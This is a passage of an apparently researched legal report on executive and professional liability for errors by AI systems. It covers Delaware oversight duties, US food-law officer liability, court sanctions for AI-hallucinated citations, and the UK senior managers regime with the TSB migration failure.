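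Other courts have dealt with executives who took a chatbot's advice. In March 2026 a Delaware judge ordered the games publisher Krafton to reinstate the head of a studio it had bought, according to Jeanfrancois (2026), in *CEO’s $250 Million ChatGPT Mistake Smacked Down in Court*. Krafton had relied on ChatGPT for legal guidance while trying to avoid paying bonuses, and the order was against the company. In Australia, TheLawyerMag's *NSW Supreme Court orders Lanmar directors to sell firm* describes two directors who used ChatGPT to try to force out a third. The chatbot treated the dispute as a matter of employment law, and the court ordered them all to sell the business. In both cases people acted on bad advice, so neither court had to decide whether an executive answers for steps that an AI system took by itself.

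### Delaware's duty of oversight

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose courts recognise a duty of oversight named after the 1996 *Caremark* case. Cadwalader's *The Ramifications of the Delaware Court of Chancery's McDonald's Decision* describes two parts to this duty. Directors must set up a system that reports problems to them and respond to "red flags", meaning signs of misconduct that reach them. Shareholders usually enforce the duty by suing on the company's behalf, so any damages go to the company.

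The Delaware Supreme Court's *Marchand II v. Barnhill* (2019) arose from the listeria contamination of ice cream made by Blue Bell Creameries in 2015. Three people died, and recalling all its products almost bankrupted the company. The defendants pointed out that Blue Bell had complied with food regulations and that managers regularly told the board about operations. But the managers decided for themselves whether those reports mentioned food safety. The judges unanimously allowed the claim to go ahead. They held that complying with regulations did not show that the board monitored safety, and that safety was "mission critical" for a company that makes only food.

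Shareholders rarely succeed in holding directors personally liable for failed oversight. Delaware companies can adopt a charter provision that frees directors from paying damages for carelessness, as Akin's *Does AI Care About Caremark?* notes, so the claimant has to show bad faith. This means showing that the directors made no good-faith effort to set up a reporting system or consciously ignored a warning. The claimant must also allege specific facts to support this at the start of the case. JD Supra's *Delaware Supreme Court Allows Caremark* calls *Marchand* a rare example of success, though the judges in that case ruled only on allegations.

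The McDonald's sexual harassment litigation shows the reach and limits of the duty of oversight. In January 2023 the Delaware Court of Chancery held in *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (2023) that officers, the executives who run a company from day to day, owe this duty as directors do. The defendant was David Fairhurst, the company's head of human resources. According to McCarter & English's *The Court of Chancery Finds That Non-Director Officers Have Oversight Duties*, his job was to provide a "safe and respectful workplace". Five weeks later the same court dismissed the claims against the directors. Paul, Weiss' *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Claims Against Directors* (2023) explains that the shareholders had criticised the directors' response to the red flags, but that this did not amount to an allegation of bad faith. Directors who respond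 inadequately but honestly therefore do not breach the duty.

### Convicting an officer who did not know

American food and drug law goes furthest in holding individuals responsible for others' work. Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, a court can convict a manager who had the authority to prevent or correct a violation and failed to do so, even if the manager did not know about it. The offence is a misdemeanour and carries up to a year in prison.

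The US Supreme Court established the doctrine in *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943). A jury had acquitted a drug company but convicted its president, who received 60 days' probation and a $500 fine on each of three counts. The Court upheld the conviction 5–4, holding that an officer with a "responsible share" in the violation could be guilty. In *United States v. Park* (1975), it upheld the conviction of the president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain that had stored food in a rat-infested warehouse. His fines totalled $250. Park had left sanitation to others, but the Court thought earlier problems at another warehouse had warned him not to rely on his subordinates.

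An officer has a defence if he was "powerless to prevent or correct the violation". FDLI's *The Responsible Corporate Officer Doctrine* adds that the law does not require officers to do what is "objectively impossible".

The Eighth Circuit's *United States of America v. Austin DeCoster* (2016) arose from one of the largest American outbreaks of salmonella. Jack DeCoster owned Quality Egg, an Iowa company with five million laying hens, and his son Peter was its chief operating officer. Tests of the barns and hens had been finding salmonella since 2006, more and more often. The DeCosters hired the experts who had helped them clear it from their Maine farms, but they tested the eggs only once before July 2010. The US government estimated that about 56,000 people fell ill that year. Inspectors found live rodents in the laying areas and manure piled to the rafters. The company had never done the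 flock testing in its written safety plan, and employees had falsified safety records and bribed an inspector.

Both men pleaded guilty. The government accepted that they had not known the eggs were contaminated. The trial judge sentenced each man to a $100,000 fine and three months in prison, and they appealed the prison sentences. The appeal court upheld them by two votes to one. Judge Murphy reasoned that the DeCosters were being punished for their own failure to prevent the outbreak, and that the record showed they had been negligent. Judge Gruender agreed with the result, but thought that *Park* requires proof of negligence before any officer can go to prison for a subordinate's violation. Judge Beam dissented, arguing that the Constitution forbids imprisonment without a guilty mind.

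### The purchasing agent under each rule

The chief executive's position depends heavily on what she did before the agent bought the eggs. Suppose the facts were one of the following.

- Careful. She had the agent tested, had it set to reject lapsed certificates, and read a weekly report on its purchases. A software fault that no reasonable test would have revealed let this farm through.
- Inattentive. She approved the agent without asking how it checked certificates, and nobody reported to her on its purchases.
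- Warned. A month earlier the quality manager had told her that the agent was buying from farms with lapsed certificates, and she let it carry on.

| Rule | Careful | Inattentive | Warned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accessory to the company's tort (England) | Not liable | Not liable | Possibly liable |
| Duty to supervise (England and Australia) | Not liable | Probably liable | Liable |
| Duty of oversight (Delaware) | Not liable | Liable only if the company had almost no food-safety reporting | Probably liable |
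| Responsible corporate officer (US food law) | Depends on the reading of *Park* | Probably guilty | Guilty |

In the first row, even a warning may not be enough, because she could know that a farm's certificate had lapsed without knowing that its eggs were contaminated. In the second, her approval counts against her if she was inattentive. Justice Middleton's reasoning concerned financial statements, but a purchasing system that controls what customers eat also seems to warrant questions before she approves it. The statutory duty on senior bank managers to take reasonable steps would probably give similar results, though a regulator imposes the penalties.

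Delaware law is more lenient toward inattentive executives. If the company still tested eggs on arrival and reported the results to the board, its failure to monitor the agent would look like carelessness, not bad faith. If it had stopped those reports because the agent now handled purchasing, the case would look much more like *Marchand*.

### Is it fair to punish without knowledge?

The objection to the responsible corporate officer doctrine is clearest in the case of the careful chief executive, who could go to prison for a purchase she did not know about and had tried to prevent. In *DeCoster v. United States*, the American association of criminal defence lawyers (NACDL) called it improper to imprison people for "the acts and thoughts of others", and said that officers find it almost impossible to defend themselves. Judge Beam relied on a 1994 case in which the Supreme Court held that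 a man whose rifle somebody had modified to fire automatically could not be guilty of having an unregistered automatic weapon unless he knew it could fire that way.

Defenders reply that the officer answers for her own omission. She accepted a position of authority over products that can hurt people, had the power to prevent the violation, and did not use it. They add that consumers cannot inspect an egg for salmonella and that prosecutors could seldom prove what an executive knew. Murray (2021) similarly argues that the doctrine is not vicarious liability and that crimes without a mental element are constitutional. Judge Murphy also said that three months was a relatively short sentence. Prosecutors have rarely sought prison under the doctrine, according to Cadwalader's *The Responsible Corporate Officer Doctrine in the Wake of DeCoster* (2017).

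This reply works well for the DeCosters, who had years of positive tests. Whether it works for the careful chief executive depends on what counts as power, since she could always have refused to buy the agent or switched it off. If that is enough, nobody who approves an autonomous system can use the defence of powerlessness, even when the system does something nobody expected.

*Park* itself suggests a narrower test. The judges said that an officer can usually prevent a violation "with no more care than society might reasonably expect". On that view, which is close to Judge Gruender's, she is guilty only if reasonable care would have stopped the purchase. She could not excuse herself by saying that the agent chose the farm, because she let it choose. An automatic block on lapsed certificates costs very little, so she would struggle to explain leaving it out. In the careful version she had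 one, and it failed for a reason that no sensible test would have found. Sending her to prison in that version would punish her for using the agent at all, which may have been a good decision if human buyers made more mistakes.

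## Has personal responsibility kept AI errors out of lawyers' court filings?

Lawyers are a good test of whether personal liability makes people check an AI system's work, because if it works on anyone, it should work on them. Their duty to check what they file in court is older than chatbots. In the best-known AI error in filings, a chatbot invents a court decision that looks genuine, which is one form of what researchers call hallucination. Anyone with a legal database can find out in a few minutes that the case does not exist. When a judge punishes a lawyer for this, the decision is normally public.

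### What a lawyer's signature certifies

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer, or a litigant who has no lawyer, to sign each paper filed in a civil case in American federal court. The signature certifies that the signer has made a reasonable inquiry and believes that existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports the legal claims. A lawyer who made a reasonable inquiry and was still wrong has not broken the rule.

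In *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989), Ray LeFlore had signed papers alleging a forgery. The trial judge found the allegation baseless and divided a $100,000 sanction between LeFlore and his law firm. The US Supreme Court held that the firm was not liable, because the rule then imposed the penalty on "the person who signed it" or the client. It reasoned that a signing lawyer cannot leave the checking to a trusted subordinate or a partner. In 1991 the Court held that a client who signs a paper also has a "personal, nondelegable responsibility".

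A lawyer who signs a filing answers for failing to apply his own judgment to it. His duty is non-delegable in a different sense from a hospital's, as is an Australian director's duty of care.

A 1993 amendment reversed the result for firms. A court must now hold a firm jointly responsible for a violation by its partner, associate or employee unless the circumstances are exceptional. The amended rule also limits a sanction to what is enough to deter the lawyer from repeating the violation and others in a similar position from doing the same.

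English law reaches a similar position through lawyers' professional duties to the court. In *R (Ayinde) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025), a barrister had cited five non-existent cases in a housing claim. In April 2025 Mr Justice Ritchie ordered her and the law centre that had instructed her to pay £2,000 each. Two senior judges then considered her conduct alongside that of a solicitor who had relied on his client's research, in which 18 of the 45 cases did not exist.

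The High Court's judgment in *Ayinde -v- London Borough of Haringey, and Al-Haroun -v- Qatar National Bank* (2025) requires lawyers to check AI research against authoritative sources, even if somebody else did the research. The judges thought the conduct of the barrister in *Ayinde* could justify contempt proceedings, but did not start them, partly because she was so junior. They referred her and another lawyer to their regulators. They also told heads of chambers and managing partners that issuing guidance was not enough, and that in future cases the court would ask what they had done to make lawyers follow it.

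### From fines to suspension

The first well-known American case was *Mata v. Avianca* in June 2023. Two New York lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the citations, the two lawyers at first stood by them and filed copies of the supposed decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. Damien Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, records a joint penalty of $5,000 against the two lawyers and their firm. They also had to write to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

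Penalties stayed near that level for about two years. In July 2025 Judge Anna Manasco of the federal court in northern Alabama called modest fines "insufficient deterrents" in *Johnson v. Dunn*. Three lawyers at Butler Snow, a large firm, had signed off on a motion with citations invented by ChatGPT. She thought a sanction should make this misuse of AI unprofitable, and that a fine has little effect when the client keeps the lawyer on, as an Alabama government agency had done. She removed the three from the case, referred them to bar regulators and ordered them to show her decision to their clients and the judges in their other cases.

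Other judges have since gone further. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a lawyer deleted fake cases but left in the legal claims they had supported, which an Oregon judge treated as a cover-up. The financial penalties, including the other side's legal fees, reached $110,204 in March 2026. Vaquill, a legal data company that analysed the database, found that this was the largest sum in it against an American lawyer in October. In June 2026 the federal appeals court for the western states suspended lawyers in *Lnu v. Blanche* from practising before it for six months and fined them $2,500 each. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York judge ended a case as a sanction for a lawyer's false citations, then ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had found them.

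These penalties are exceptional. Vaquill found a dollar figure in 158 of the American entries involving lawyers, and the median was $3,000. Courts also tend to impose the heavier penalties for what the lawyer did after somebody noticed the error. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, fined a lawyer $2,500 in *Fletcher v. Experian* and said that candour would probably have led to a lighter sanction. The judges in *Lnu* said that candour might have had the same effect. Lawyers therefore have a stronger reason to admit an error than to check their citations before filing.

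### What Charlotin counts

The database covers court decisions rather than errors, so it omits bad citations that a lawyer quietly withdraws or that nobody notices. It includes decisions that discuss AI use in more than a passing reference and in which the court finds or implies that a party relied on hallucinated material. Charlotin also includes a few decisions in which nobody confirmed the use of AI. An entry may record only a warning.

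*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Charlotin had found 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. The quarterly number fell from 462 in the first quarter of the year to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, or from about 154 a month to 125. The fourth quarter had produced 117 by 23 November, about 65 a month.

A delay in collecting decisions probably explains some of that fall. Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) counted 719 cases up to mid-December 2025. In October 2026, *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), a paper on legal AI, gave a total of 2,203, of which 1,264 dated from 2026. The other 939 were from earlier years, so Charlotin must have added many older decisions after the end of 2025. The counts for recent months will probably grow in the same way.

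Lawyers account for a minority of the entries. Vaquill had counted 1,492 American cases by 12 October 2026, 885 involving people representing themselves and 587 involving lawyers. The lawyers' cases numbered 4 in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to that date. Lawyers are also a minority in Britain. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, which includes suspected cases, Lee (2026) attributes 64% of entries to people without lawyers and 18% to lawyers or their firms.

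### Does a rising count mean that liability has failed?

Judge Manasco thought so. If fines and embarrassment worked, she reasoned, there would be fewer cases to cite. But the count depends on several things besides how careful lawyers are. Roughly,

N = F × e × (1 − c) × d

where N is the number of cases that reach the database, F is the number of filings drafted with AI, e is the share of those drafts that contain an invented case, c is the share of bad drafts that lawyers correct before filing, and d is the share of the remaining errors that a court notices and writes about. Personal liability is supposed to raise c. N can still rise if lawyers use AI more, or if judges look harder.

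In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave 92 legal drafting tasks to eight versions of ChatGPT and checked more than 8,000 citations. The best version, from mid-2024, invented or mismatched 1.23% of its citations. As a hypothetical example, American lawyers might have drafted 100,000 briefs with AI in roughly the first nine months of 2026, with 20 citations in each. At that error rate, and if errors occur independently, about 22,000 of the briefs (22%) would contain at least one bad citation before anyone checked.

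The database has 361 cases involving lawyers for that period. If courts caught every error, lawyers must have corrected more than 98% of the bad drafts. If courts caught only one in ten, lawyers corrected about 84% and filed some 3,600 bad briefs. The count can't show whether lawyers' checking was excellent or mediocre, because nobody has measured the share of errors that courts catch.

*AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, by Clio, a company that sells software to law firms, compares about 955 American hallucination cases with some 40 million cases filed since the start of 2023, a rate of one in 41,000. Clio warns that some errors escape notice and that its figures include filings prepared without AI. The rate therefore does not show how often AI-assisted filings contain errors. No study seems to have measured that, or surveyed law firms before and after the sanctions to find out whether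 they check citations differently.

People without lawyers offer a rough comparison, because they are subject to Rule 11 too but have no licence to lose. Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* found 114 American cases involving lawyers up to October 2025 and 160 involving self-represented litigants. Lawyers' share was therefore 42%, and in Vaquill's count a year later it was 40%. If harsher sanctions had made lawyers much more careful, their share should have fallen further. But AI use may have spread at different speeds in the two groups, so this is weak evidence against deterrence.

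The recent decline does not clearly support deterrence either. Charlotin mainly credits better AI tools, and thinks there are not that many cases "all things considered". Liu and colleagues are less confident about the tools. In their experiment, GPT-5.1, the free version of ChatGPT in late 2025, got 6.57% of its citations wrong, several times the rate of the mid-2024 version, and put more citations into each document. The experiment ended with that version, so it cannot explain what happened in 2026, and paid tools may have improved more than free ones.

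### Errors that are easy and hard to catch

Theories of deterrence generally give more weight to the chance of being caught than to the size of the penalty. A lawyer who cites an invented case is likely to be caught if anybody looks it up, and opposing lawyers have good reason to, because exposing a fake citation can win them the argument and their costs. Even so, Belanger (2025) reports in *It's "frighteningly likely" many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says* that a Georgia judge issued an order that relied on apparently fake cases. An appeals court later set it aside.

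A real case that does not support the lawyer's point is harder to catch than a non-existent one, because somebody has to read it and judge whether it fits. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from old appeal briefs and had a GPT-5-based AI agent look for them. In their blog post *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, they report that it found every non-existent citation but only 84% of the misrepresented cases. The scores in the paper imply that more than half of the agent's warnings were false alarms, so a person would still have to check them.

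According to *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026), the Fifth Circuit said in February 2026 that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law. This could be because lawyers, or their software, have started to check that a case exists without reading it, or because AI tools have stopped inventing cases but still misread real ones. Either way, a falling count of fake citations may overstate how much filings have improved.

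### The lawyer, the firm or both?

Judges have used their power over firms unevenly, despite the 1993 amendment.

| Case | Lawyers | Firm |
|---|---|---|
| *Mata* (2023) | $5,000, jointly with the firm | Jointly liable for the $5,000 |
| *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025) | Disqualification, referral to regulators | No sanction |
| *Billups* (Mississippi, 2025) | Disqualification, duty to notify other judges | Sanctioned alongside the lawyers |
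| *Lnu v. Blanche* (2026) | $2,500 each, six-month suspension | Two years of certifying its filings |

Butler Snow avoided a sanction because it had a written AI policy and cooperated with the court, according to Legal AI Governance, a website that summarises such cases. Since June 2023 the policy had required written approval and independent verification, but the three lawyers ignored it, and fake cases still reached the court. The policy may have prevented errors by other lawyers at the firm, but we can't tell from this case. The *AI sanction cases archive* (2025) records that the judge in *Billups* instead ordered an internal audit of every substantive filing in the case. An audit can find errors that a policy has failed to prevent.

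Half of the firms in Pfefferkorn's sample were lawyers practising alone, who already bear the whole penalty for an error and have nobody else in the office to check their work. Another 40% had between 2 and 25 lawyers. Pfefferkorn describes lawyers with heavy caseloads and little support, for whom a chatbot is an appealing way to save time. Larger firms may make fewer mistakes because they have librarians and junior staff, or they may appear less often in the sample only because small firms make up most of the American profession. Five lawyers appeared in more than one case. One appeared in four within 30 days, though he may have filed all the papers before anyone punished him.

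Judges have also begun to hold lawyers responsible for their colleagues' citations. According to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, a Delaware judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over one brief but fined only two of them. The third, a local lawyer, accepted responsibility for the brief despite having received it at the last minute.

### Making lawyers declare their use of AI

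Some courts require a separate statement about AI. Canada's Federal Court has required one since late 2023 for filings that contain AI-generated content. Chief Justice Paul Crampton said in CBA National's *'If you're going to be using AI, we want to know'* that "only three or four" of almost 28,000 filings in 2024 included it. He told Schmitz (2025), in *CJ Crampton says Federal Court 'won't hesitate' to impose costs on lawyers*, that more than half the room raise their hands at legal conferences when someone asks who uses AI. Not all of them use it for court filings, but so few statements are hard to explain unless many lawyers disregard the rule.

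The court first ordered a lawyer to pay costs personally for this in June 2025, and the amount was C$100. It had discovered the undeclared AI use only because the filing contained two fake citations, so a lawyer who breaks the declaration rule but checks the citations is very unlikely to be caught. Declaring AI use invites closer scrutiny from the other side, as Crampton wanted, but this gives lawyers a reason not to declare it.

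Ontario's courts instead require a certificate that every case cited is authentic. Law360 Canada points out that a declaration of AI use does not show whether the citations are real. A false certificate is at least easy to expose, whatever tool the lawyer used. Florida has adopted a similar requirement, and Texas and the State Bar of California have each proposed one.

The objection to requiring a separate certificate is that a lawyer's signature already certifies a filing under Rule 11, and a lawyer who signs without reading can sign a second statement just as quickly. Pfefferkorn expects some lawyers to certify that they understand the risks and then file invented cases anyway. The Fifth Circuit considered a certification rule for all its cases and decided against it. In *Lnu*, the court required certificates only from the firm it had sanctioned, whose filings it now had a reason to check.

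## What do banking accountability regimes demand of a senior manager?

A judge who finds a false citation in a court filing can question the lawyer who signed it, but nobody signs for everything a large bank does. In June 2013 the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, a group of British MPs and peers, reported on why so few senior bankers had faced consequences for the financial crisis and the scandals that followed. It found that some had claimed not to know what their staff were doing, while others had hidden behind committees, whose decisions were made collectively and so could not be pinned on any one person.

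Parliament legislated the same year, and the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SMCR) began for banks on 7 March 2016. It later expanded to insurers and most other financial firms. Two regulators run it. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how firms treat customers and markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the safety and soundness of banks and insurers. Each firm must settle in advance which executive is responsible for what. If the firm then breaks a rule, the regulators can penalise the executive responsible for that area only if she did too little to prevent it.

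### Putting names to responsibilities

Nobody may take a top job in a bank without a regulator's approval, except as short-term cover. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA)'s *Strengthening individual accountability in banking* (2026), guidance also known as SS28/15, lists these jobs, which include the chief executive, the heads of finance, risk, internal audit and compliance, the head of any very large business area, and the chairs of the board and its main committees. The Chief Operations function belongs to whoever is responsible for the bank's internal operations and technology. The PRA expects to approve human beings, so a bank cannot appoint a consultancy firm as its chief risk officer.

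The regulators also publish a list of 32 responsibilities, such as stress-testing and compliance with the rules on outsourcing. A bank must assign each applicable responsibility to a senior manager, though banks with assets of £250 million or less need to assign only nine. Two managers may share a responsibility, but each then answers for all of it. The PRA gives the example of a trading division with two heads of equal rank, one of whom in practice runs shares and the other bonds. If a breach occurs on the shares side, the regulator may ask both to show what they did, and will consider their different roles in deciding whether each did enough.

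Every senior manager has a Statement of Responsibilities, which sets out the areas she manages. The PRA suggests up to 300 words for each responsibility and objects to statements that read like generic job descriptions. The statement should also include major projects with an end date, such as an overhaul of the bank's IT. The firm must also keep a Management Responsibilities Map, which combines the statements with reporting lines, the remits of committees and the reasons for any shared responsibilities.

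Conduct rules apply on top of these documents. Everyone they cover must act with integrity, use due skill, care and diligence, and be open with the regulators. Senior managers must also take reasonable steps to ensure that their part of the business is under effective control and complies with the rules, supervise what they delegate, and disclose anything the regulators would reasonably expect to know. A person breaks a conduct rule only by acting deliberately or by falling below a reasonable standard. The firm must check and certify every year that less senior staff who could do serious harm are fit for their jobs.

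A senior manager cannot easily claim that a failure happened in somebody else's area if her own statement of responsibilities includes it. A committee's decision does not protect her either, because the PRA holds senior managers accountable for their individual contributions to collective decisions. The statement is not conclusive, however, and if it is out of date, the PRA can look at what she did in practice.

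### The legal test

The *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* sets out the FCA's test for misconduct in section 66A and the PRA's matching test in section 66B. A senior manager can commit misconduct by breaking a conduct rule or by being knowingly concerned in the firm's breach. Under the duty of responsibility, which Parliament added in 2016, the regulator must establish four things, but it does not have to show that she knew about the breach.

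1. She was a senior manager at the time.
2. The firm broke a regulatory requirement.
3. She was responsible for managing the activity in which the breach occurred.
4. She failed to take the steps that could reasonably be expected of someone in her position to prevent the breach or bring it to an end.

The regulator can act against a senior manager even if the firm's breach is not serious, but it must be satisfied that doing so is appropriate. It can fine her whatever amount it considers appropriate, suspend her approval or attach conditions to it for up to two years, limit how long the approval lasts, or publish a statement of her misconduct. Under section 66 of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, it has six years to begin proceedings after it learns of the misconduct, or three for older cases. A senior manager whose reckless decision causes a bank to fail can also be prosecuted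 for a separate criminal offence, which carries a maximum sentence of seven years in prison.

The duty of responsibility therefore resembles the duty to supervise that English judges applied to the directors of Barings, but differs from the American food-safety doctrine, which allows a court to convict an officer without proof of carelessness.

### Who has to prove it

The 2013 legislation would have been much tougher on managers. If a regulator showed that the firm had broken a rule in a manager's area, she would have been guilty of misconduct unless she could satisfy the regulator that she had taken reasonable steps. Critics called this a presumption of guilt.

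The Treasury abandoned the reversed burden of proof in October 2015, five months before it was due to take effect. It wanted to extend the senior managers regime to all authorised financial firms, including mortgage brokers and consumer lenders. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *Extending the senior managers regime to all FSMA authorised persons*, it proposed replacing the reversal with a single statutory duty for senior managers throughout the industry. Kingsley Napley's *Holding individuals to account in financial services* quotes the Treasury's undertaking to amend the commencement order so that the reversal would not take effect with the rest of the regime.

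Some supporters of the change thought the original rule unjust. Lord Garel-Jones, a Conservative peer, told the House of Lords that dropping it restored "the principle of natural fairness", as Parallel Parliament's *Bank of England and Financial Services Bill [HL] Debate* (2015) records. City A.M.'s *Treasury backs down on controversial guilty until proven innocent rule for bankers* reports that others feared the best bankers would leave London. Skadden's *The UK Softens Its Approach to Senior Banker Regulatory Liability* (2015) called the new arrangement "a return to a more normal position", in which the regulator has to prove what the manager should have done but did not.

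Some MPs suspected that the banks had won. Andrew Bailey, then head of the PRA, denied that lawyers had cowed him and told the Treasury Committee that the substance of the regime was intact, according to Central Banking's *BoE's Bailey defends dropping reverse burden of proof*. He was right that a manager still has to do the same things, but the burden of proof decides cases in which the evidence is missing. Suppose a manager says that she questioned a supplier closely by telephone, and neither side has a record of the call. Under the abandoned rule, she might well have lost because she could not prove it. Now the regulator has to persuade a tribunal that the conversation did not happen or was inadequate. The New South Wales statute on child abuse reverses the burden of proof, as the Treasury's abandoned rule would have done.

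### What counts as reasonable steps

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) compares what a senior manager did with what someone in her position could reasonably have done in the circumstances at the time, without hindsight. It lists several considerations that affect how much it expects. It sets no minimum standard and offers no safe harbour, meaning a set of steps that would always protect a manager.

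- The size and complexity of the firm.
- What the manager knew or ought to have known, allowing for how long she had been in the job and how well her predecessor handed it over.
- The expertise she had, or should have had, for the role.
- What else she could have done, and how quickly.
- Her actual responsibilities and how they fitted with those of other senior managers.
- Whether she delegated anything, and if so whether she arranged, managed and monitored the delegation properly.
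- The wider circumstances, including whether she set her priorities after a proper assessment of the risks.

The PRA also gives examples of steps that might count in her favour. She could review the business when she takes over, put policies in place and check that people follow them, and make sure that control staff have enough resources. She could get expert advice or assurance from inside or outside the firm. She should obtain management information and question it critically. If a breach is continuing, the PRA looks at how she has responded.

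Section 6.2 of the FCA's penalties manual has a similar list, which includes whether the manager took reasonable care in considering the information available, reached reasonable conclusions, and followed up concerns. It puts particular weight on understanding. A manager who is not an expert should seek an adequate explanation from someone who is, get independent advice where appropriate, and keep an appropriate level of understanding of a matter after delegating it.

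The PRA may look at minutes, organisation charts, emails, recordings of telephone calls and correspondence with regulators to find out what a manager did. A manager who asked good questions but left no record of them therefore has a weaker defence, even though she does not formally have to prove anything.

### The delegation rule

Senior managers may delegate, and in a large bank they have to. Senior Manager Conduct Rule 3 requires them to take reasonable steps to ensure that "any delegation of your responsibilities is to an ..." and to "oversee the discharge of the delegated responsibility effectively". A manager breaks the rule by, for example, handing over part of the business without reasonable grounds to believe that the delegate has the necessary capacity, competence, knowledge, seniority or skill.

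The rule covers outside contractors as well as employees, but it uses the word "person", and the PRA's guidance refers to "an individual or individuals". The drafters evidently had people in mind. Whether a manager can satisfy the rule when she hands a task to software is a separate question, but the wording resembles the language in Australian company law that Chief Justice Bell found ill-suited to AI.

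The PRA accepts that a senior manager need not personally put control systems in place, provided that she takes reasonable steps to ensure that they exist and that problems reach people senior enough to deal with them. It also accepts that she is unlikely to be an expert in every aspect of a complex business. But she should understand its risks, ask for an explanation when profits are unusually high or volatile, and test any implausible answer.

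### TSB and its chief information officer

The PRA applied these ideas to outsourced technology after a failure at TSB, a British retail bank with about 5.2 million customers. TSB separated from Lloyds Banking Group in 2014 but kept renting Lloyds' computer systems. In 2015 the Spanish bank Sabadell bought TSB, partly because it expected to save money by moving TSB's customers to a version of its own platform. Sabadell's IT subsidiaries, together known as SABIS, were to design, build, test and run the new system.

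TSB's chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, had been chief executive of SABIS's Spanish company until October 2015. At TSB he held a senior management function and was accountable for IT, for building and carrying out the migration, and for the outsourcing relationship with SABIS. The bank's risk register also named him as the owner of the risk that the migration would cause operational instability.

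SABIS relied on 85 subcontractors, and TSB had no contracts with them. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2022) to TSB records that SABIS had no experience of managing a large number of British subcontractors, and that TSB never comprehensively assessed whether SABIS could do the job in the time allowed.

TSB planned to switch systems in November 2017. By September it was far behind and decided to work out a new timetable. Nine days later, before finishing that timetable, it publicly announced that it would make the move in the first quarter of 2018. Services it had already moved, including the mobile app and cash machines, were having problems. An October report by Abarca and other executives found that some incidents came from errors in building the systems that testing had missed, and that recovery was too slow.

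TSB had two data centres, designed to run together so that one could keep the bank going if the other failed. The plan was to test both under load, but around the end of February 2018 the IT department agreed to SABIS's proposal to test only one. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2022) says that the full test would probably have found the fault that later cut customers off from internet and mobile banking. TSB's staff regarded the choice as purely technical, made it outside the proper committee, and did not tell the board.

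On 5 April 2018 SABIS sent Abarca a letter confirming that it was ready. Some tests were unfinished, but SABIS wrote that "we feel comfortable that we will not find any cause for concern". The letter also referred to written assurances from three of SABIS's four critical subcontractors. The fourth assurance arrived on 10 April, the day the board met to decide whether to commit to leaving Lloyds. All but one of the four assurances listed unfinished tasks or tests.

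Abarca then had to tell the board whether SABIS was ready. His statement of 17 April covered this in one paragraph, which ended, "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon." The 972-page memorandum for the board included his statement but not the letter from SABIS.

The switch took place over the weekend of 20 to 22 April. The data moved successfully, but online, mobile and telephone banking failed. Technology also failed in the branches, where customers who could not reach the bank any other way were queuing. Going back to the Lloyds system was practically impossible, and TSB did not return to normal until 10 December. By April 2019 it had received 225,492 complaints and paid £32.7 million in redress. According to Finextra's *TSB fined £48.6 million over operational resilience failures*, the episode cost the bank £366 million and led to the chief executive losing his job.

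In December 2022 the Bank of England announced fines of £48.65 million on TSB, made up of £29.75 million from the FCA and £18.9 million from the PRA. The total would have been £69.5 million if TSB had not settled early.

Four months later the PRA fined Abarca. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023) identifies several things that he failed to do.

- He did not ensure that TSB formally reassessed SABIS's ability and capacity after the problems with the services that had moved early.
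- He did not obtain enough assurance that SABIS and its critical subcontractors had completed their preparations, or that SABIS was managing those subcontractors properly. He knew that tests were outstanding on 5 April but did not ask for an updated confirmation before the board decided on 18 April.
- He relied too heavily on SABIS's letter without investigating or challenging it. The PRA described the letter as, to some extent, a statement "of good intention or expectations" and not of work already done.
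- He did not consider the risks of the outsourcing arrangement as a whole, including whether SABIS could provide the services that had yet to move.

The PRA started with a fine of 15% of his £777,357 income for the previous tax year, or £116,600, and reduced it by 30% because he settled. That left £81,620, about a tenth of a year's income. The PRA did not find that he had been dishonest or reckless, and it acknowledged that he had been instrumental in postponing the migration in 2017.

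The PRA acted against Abarca under Senior Manager Conduct Rule 2, which requires a senior manager to take reasonable steps to ensure that the business complies with the rules. It did not use the duty of responsibility in section 66B, which also depends on whether the manager took reasonable steps. Because Abarca settled, no tribunal tested the PRA's view of what he should have done.

Abarca answered for his own failure to check SABIS's work. The PRA's statement that senior managers "cannot outsource their responsibilities" sounds like a non-delegable duty, but such a duty would have made him answer for SABIS's mistakes, as a school answers for a careless lifeguard's. If he had insisted on completed test results, reassessed SABIS after the early failures and told the board frankly about the remaining risks, he would probably have had a good defence even if the system had still collapsed, though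 TSB would still have had to compensate its customers.

The decision to test only one data centre probably let the worst fault through, but the PRA did not fine Abarca for it. It fined him over the quality of the assurance he obtained. A longer letter with the same vague promises would not have exposed the gap in testing, but better assurance might have, because anyone who asked exactly what SABIS had tested would have had a chance to notice that one data centre was missing.

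### Other countries

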